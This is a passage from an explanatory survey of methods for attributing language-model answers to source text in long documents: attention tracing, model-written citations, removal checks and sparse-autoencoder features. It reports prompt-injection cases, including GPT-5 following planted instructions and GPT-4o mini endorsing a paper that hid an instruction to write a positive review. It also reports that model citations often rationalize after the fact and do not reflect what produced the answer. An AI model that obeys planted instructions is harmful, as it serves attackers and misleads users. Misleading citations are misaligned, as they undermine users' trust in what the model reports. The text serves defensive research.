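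The table shows two tests with Llama 3.1 8B. The first is the main TracLLM test, which uses stories with planted text. In the second, the model answers HotpotQA questions from 50 texts retrieved from a database, to which an attacker has added five false texts per question.

| method | precision, stories | seconds, stories | precision, false texts | seconds, false texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average attention | 0.72 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
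| AT2 | 0.86 | 4.0 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96 | 44 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| each passage alone | 0.95 | 5.4 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 645 | 0.80 | 135 |
| citations written by the model | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.68 | 0.9 |

AttnTrace matched TracLLM on the stories in a fifteenth of the time and was much more accurate on the false texts. For planted texts that work only in combination, both had a recall of 98%, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389.

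AT2 did worse than plain averaging on the false texts. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the useful heads differ from task to task. It may also be because AT2 adds up the attention on a passage's tokens instead of averaging it, which favours long passages. This makes no difference in the stories, where every passage has 100 words, but retrieved texts can differ in length.

The attention weights of closed models aren't public, so Wang and colleagues ran the answers of models such as GPT-5 through Llama and used Llama's attention instead. When they deleted the five passages this method identified, the share of GPT-5's answers that followed a planted instruction fell from 60% to zero. In another case, GPT-4o mini strongly recommended accepting an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the 100-word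 segment with that instruction first. A stand-in model works well here because most models react to such an instruction in the same way, but it is less certain that they react alike to ordinary contract clauses.

### One run with eight heads

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work to a single run and also covers images. It uses only eight of the 1,536 attention heads in Qwen3-VL, a 30-billion-parameter model that processes text and images.

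To choose the heads, they run the model twice on each of 90 questions with known evidence, once with the original document and once with the evidence replaced by material of the same size from another document. They keep the heads whose attention there falls most, which excludes heads that attend to that place regardless of its content. Because the test measures changes in attention and not in the answer, it finds heads that locate evidence but does not show that the model's answer depends on them.

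For a new document, the program averages the eight heads' attention over sliding windows of 144 tokens and returns the best window, the best images or both. This took 2.16 seconds per question, compared with 15.67 seconds for prompting the same model to name its evidence. Peak memory was 63 GB, compared with 78 GB for prompting. The comparison leaves out documents on which prompting ran out of memory. It also uses no specialized serving software, which would probably make prompting faster.

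Tran and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision and recall. For evidence in images, the method scored 0.78 and prompting 0.62. For evidence in text, the scores were 0.60 and 0.49, but numbering every paragraph and prompting the model to cite the numbers scored 0.76. Part of this lead probably comes from the paragraphs being about as long as the known evidence, since F1 falls when the model quotes too much or too little. Even so, numbered citations look like the better choice for a contract without pictures.

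The known evidence in this test is the material from which a language model wrote the question, so a high score doesn't establish faithfulness.

### Citations written by the model

To get citations, the user numbers the sentences or passages of a document and asks the model to put the number of the supporting one after each statement. This adds a few output tokens, works on closed models and gives readers references they can check without understanding attribution scores. But the model generates these citations as part of its answer, so they don't measure which passages produced that answer.

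A model may recall from its training how high the 1922 Everest expedition climbed, write that figure and then cite a passage that confirms it. The citation is correct, but the passage didn't produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the source supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines what leads Llama 3.1 8B to add a citation. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and copied internal activations from one run into the other. Copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. This suggests that the model checks whether the subject of the question appears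 in the document. The activation at the answer was not among the most influential.

When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved in citing by 20%, over 90% of missing citations appeared and the answers hardly changed. So the model seems to produce citations partly in parallel with its answers. The experiment used short documents and single facts, but the same shortcut could easily go wrong in a contract, where "Illinois" may appear in an address as well as in the governing-law clause.

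Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily shared wording can change which passage a model cites. They had Qwen2.5 7B answer questions from five short passages, then copied four words from one of its statements into a passage it hadn't cited for that statement, and asked again. In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

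Citations moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a dataset of web texts. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers moved their citations about as often, although the study could have missed differences below about seven percentage points. The altered passage contains part of the statement, so citing it isn't absurd, and the model may have used the added words in its second answer. The results show that citations are sensitive to wording, but they don't show that one in seven of the original citations was unfaithful. This sensitivity is a bigger problem in long documents, because many of their passages share words with the answer.

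### Checking citations by removing the cited text

A more direct check deletes the cited text. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, calculate two scores for each citation:

necessity = log p(statement | full text) − log p(statement | text without the cited sentences)

sufficiency = log p(statement | cited sentences alone) − log p(statement | full text).

Suppose the statement that Illinois law governs the contract has a probability of 0.8 with the full text, 0.2 without the cited clause and 0.7 with the clause alone. Necessity is then 1.39 and sufficiency −0.13, which total 1.25. If an appendix repeats the clause, necessity falls to 0 and the total to −0.13, although the citation is just as good. The check needs one run on nearly the full text and one on a few sentences, which together take just over two seconds for the contract.

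Chuang and colleagues used the total to choose the best of up to ten sets of citations for each statement, then trained the model to prefer those choices. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to cite, and its F1 on long documents rose from 73.8 to 79.1. The original Llama scored only 19.7 when asked to cite, while ContextCite scored 68.9 on the same model with 256 copies, so a small model without special training is much worse at naming its sources than a method that measures them. However, GPT-4o judged these citations by whether the source supported the statement, so the scores don't show how far faithfulness improved.

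*DocTrace* (2026) presents a system that answers questions about long documents and links its reasoning to blocks of the source, and tests whether those blocks affect the answers. Masking the cited blocks changed the answer in 264 of 319 cases (82.8%), while masking the same number of uncited blocks changed it in 30 of 313 (9.6%). This is good evidence that the cited blocks matter as a group, at least for questions the system had answered correctly. It doesn't show that every citation was needed, because the test masked all the cited blocks together.

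In a worked example in *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a model ten retrieved documents and asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. They then removed the documents one at a time. Removing one of the documents the model had cited had little effect, while removing any one of seven it hadn't cited changed the output. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the influence score mostly measures how many words of the answer change, so harmless rewording counts. The threshold is normally the median score, which labels about half the documents influential in any example. Since the model could cite at most two, some uncited documents will nearly always seem influential. To save computation, they skipped the removal test in their full run of 7,405 questions.

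Training can also make a model's citations better reflect its reasoning. *REFACT* (2026) describes a model that restates facts from a long text before it answers and is rewarded when those facts are enough to produce the answer. The paper reports that citations improved and that answers responded more faithfully to changes in the facts.

Checks like these matter most when someone may have tampered with the document. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who plants an instruction in the document can also use it to tell the model which passages to cite.

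### Learned features and concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers name each feature, usually with a language model's help, based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

Standard autoencoders work on one token at a time. With 128 active features per token, the 20,000-token contract has 2.56 million feature activations in every layer that the autoencoder covers, far too many to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, first average the activations x over a whole span of T tokens, such as one turn in a conversation:

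x̄ = (1/T) · Σ xₜ.

The autoencoder then describes this average with about 128 features, however long the span is. Averaging smooths out details that change from word to word and keeps what many tokens share, such as topic and tone. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training one such autoencoder on four GPUs took about an hour and a half per pass through the data.

Der and colleagues tried the features on documents about 150 times as long as the average training text. A 26,920-token investment report activated features for stock advice, macroeconomics and company earnings. A 30,023-token paper on drawing realistic grass activated features for computer graphics and academic writing, but also one for video game tips and lore. The researchers selected these two examples from about 50 documents.

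The features can also attribute an answer to paragraphs. The program uses gradients to estimate how strongly each feature of a paragraph affects the output, then adds up the estimates and gives each paragraph a percentage of the total. Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions, along with eight separate questions that each targeted one paragraph. For the baseline, they replaced the question with a neutral request to write a few sentences to the reader. The table shows the target paragraph's share at baseline and how many percentage points it rose when the model received the question.

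| question | baseline share | rise, averaged features | rise, token features |
|---|---|---|---|
| the assistant's name and maker | 20.2% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| a user who feels hopeless | 6.2% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| a multiplication | 6.2% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| the presidential election | 8.5% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a recent event | 5.1% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| a pasta recipe | 9.1% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| a sonnet | 4.4% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| fish near coral reefs | 13.8% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

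The target's share rose every time, which is unlikely to be chance, but the rises are tiny. With the multiplication, the paragraph on mathematics went from 6.2% to 7.0%, still less than the 8.3% it would get if all 12 paragraphs had equal shares. A user who saw only the final shares would probably not pick it out, so the comparison with a neutral request is essential, and it isn't obvious what a neutral question about a contract would be. Averaging makes the result much smaller but didn't improve the attribution, since features for single tokens gave almost the same rises.

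The test also assumes that the model used the paragraph each question was written for. Deleting that paragraph would show whether it did. In a separate check on 300 conversations, Der and colleagues changed features directly and compared the effects with their gradient estimates. The estimates nearly always had the right direction, but their correlation with the measured effects was weaker for averaged features and fell as the conversations grew from two turns to six. This suggests that the estimates may be less reliable for 50-page documents.

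Averaged features give a good overview but lose detail. When a language model compared lists of features with a summary of the text, it judged the averaged features more complete in 88% of comparisons. But when given only the features, it picked the right text out of ten 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% of the time with the strongest token features.

The same trade-off applies to concepts in general. *Focus-LIME* gives the example of a contract, where a concept-based explanation may correctly name "jurisdiction clause" but can't show which words determined the decision. The phrase is easy to read, but it would fit a contract under Illinois law and one under New York law equally well, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the model took "Illinois" from a company's address. To find that out, the reader has to go back to the text, change the word in one place at a time and see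 when the answer changes.
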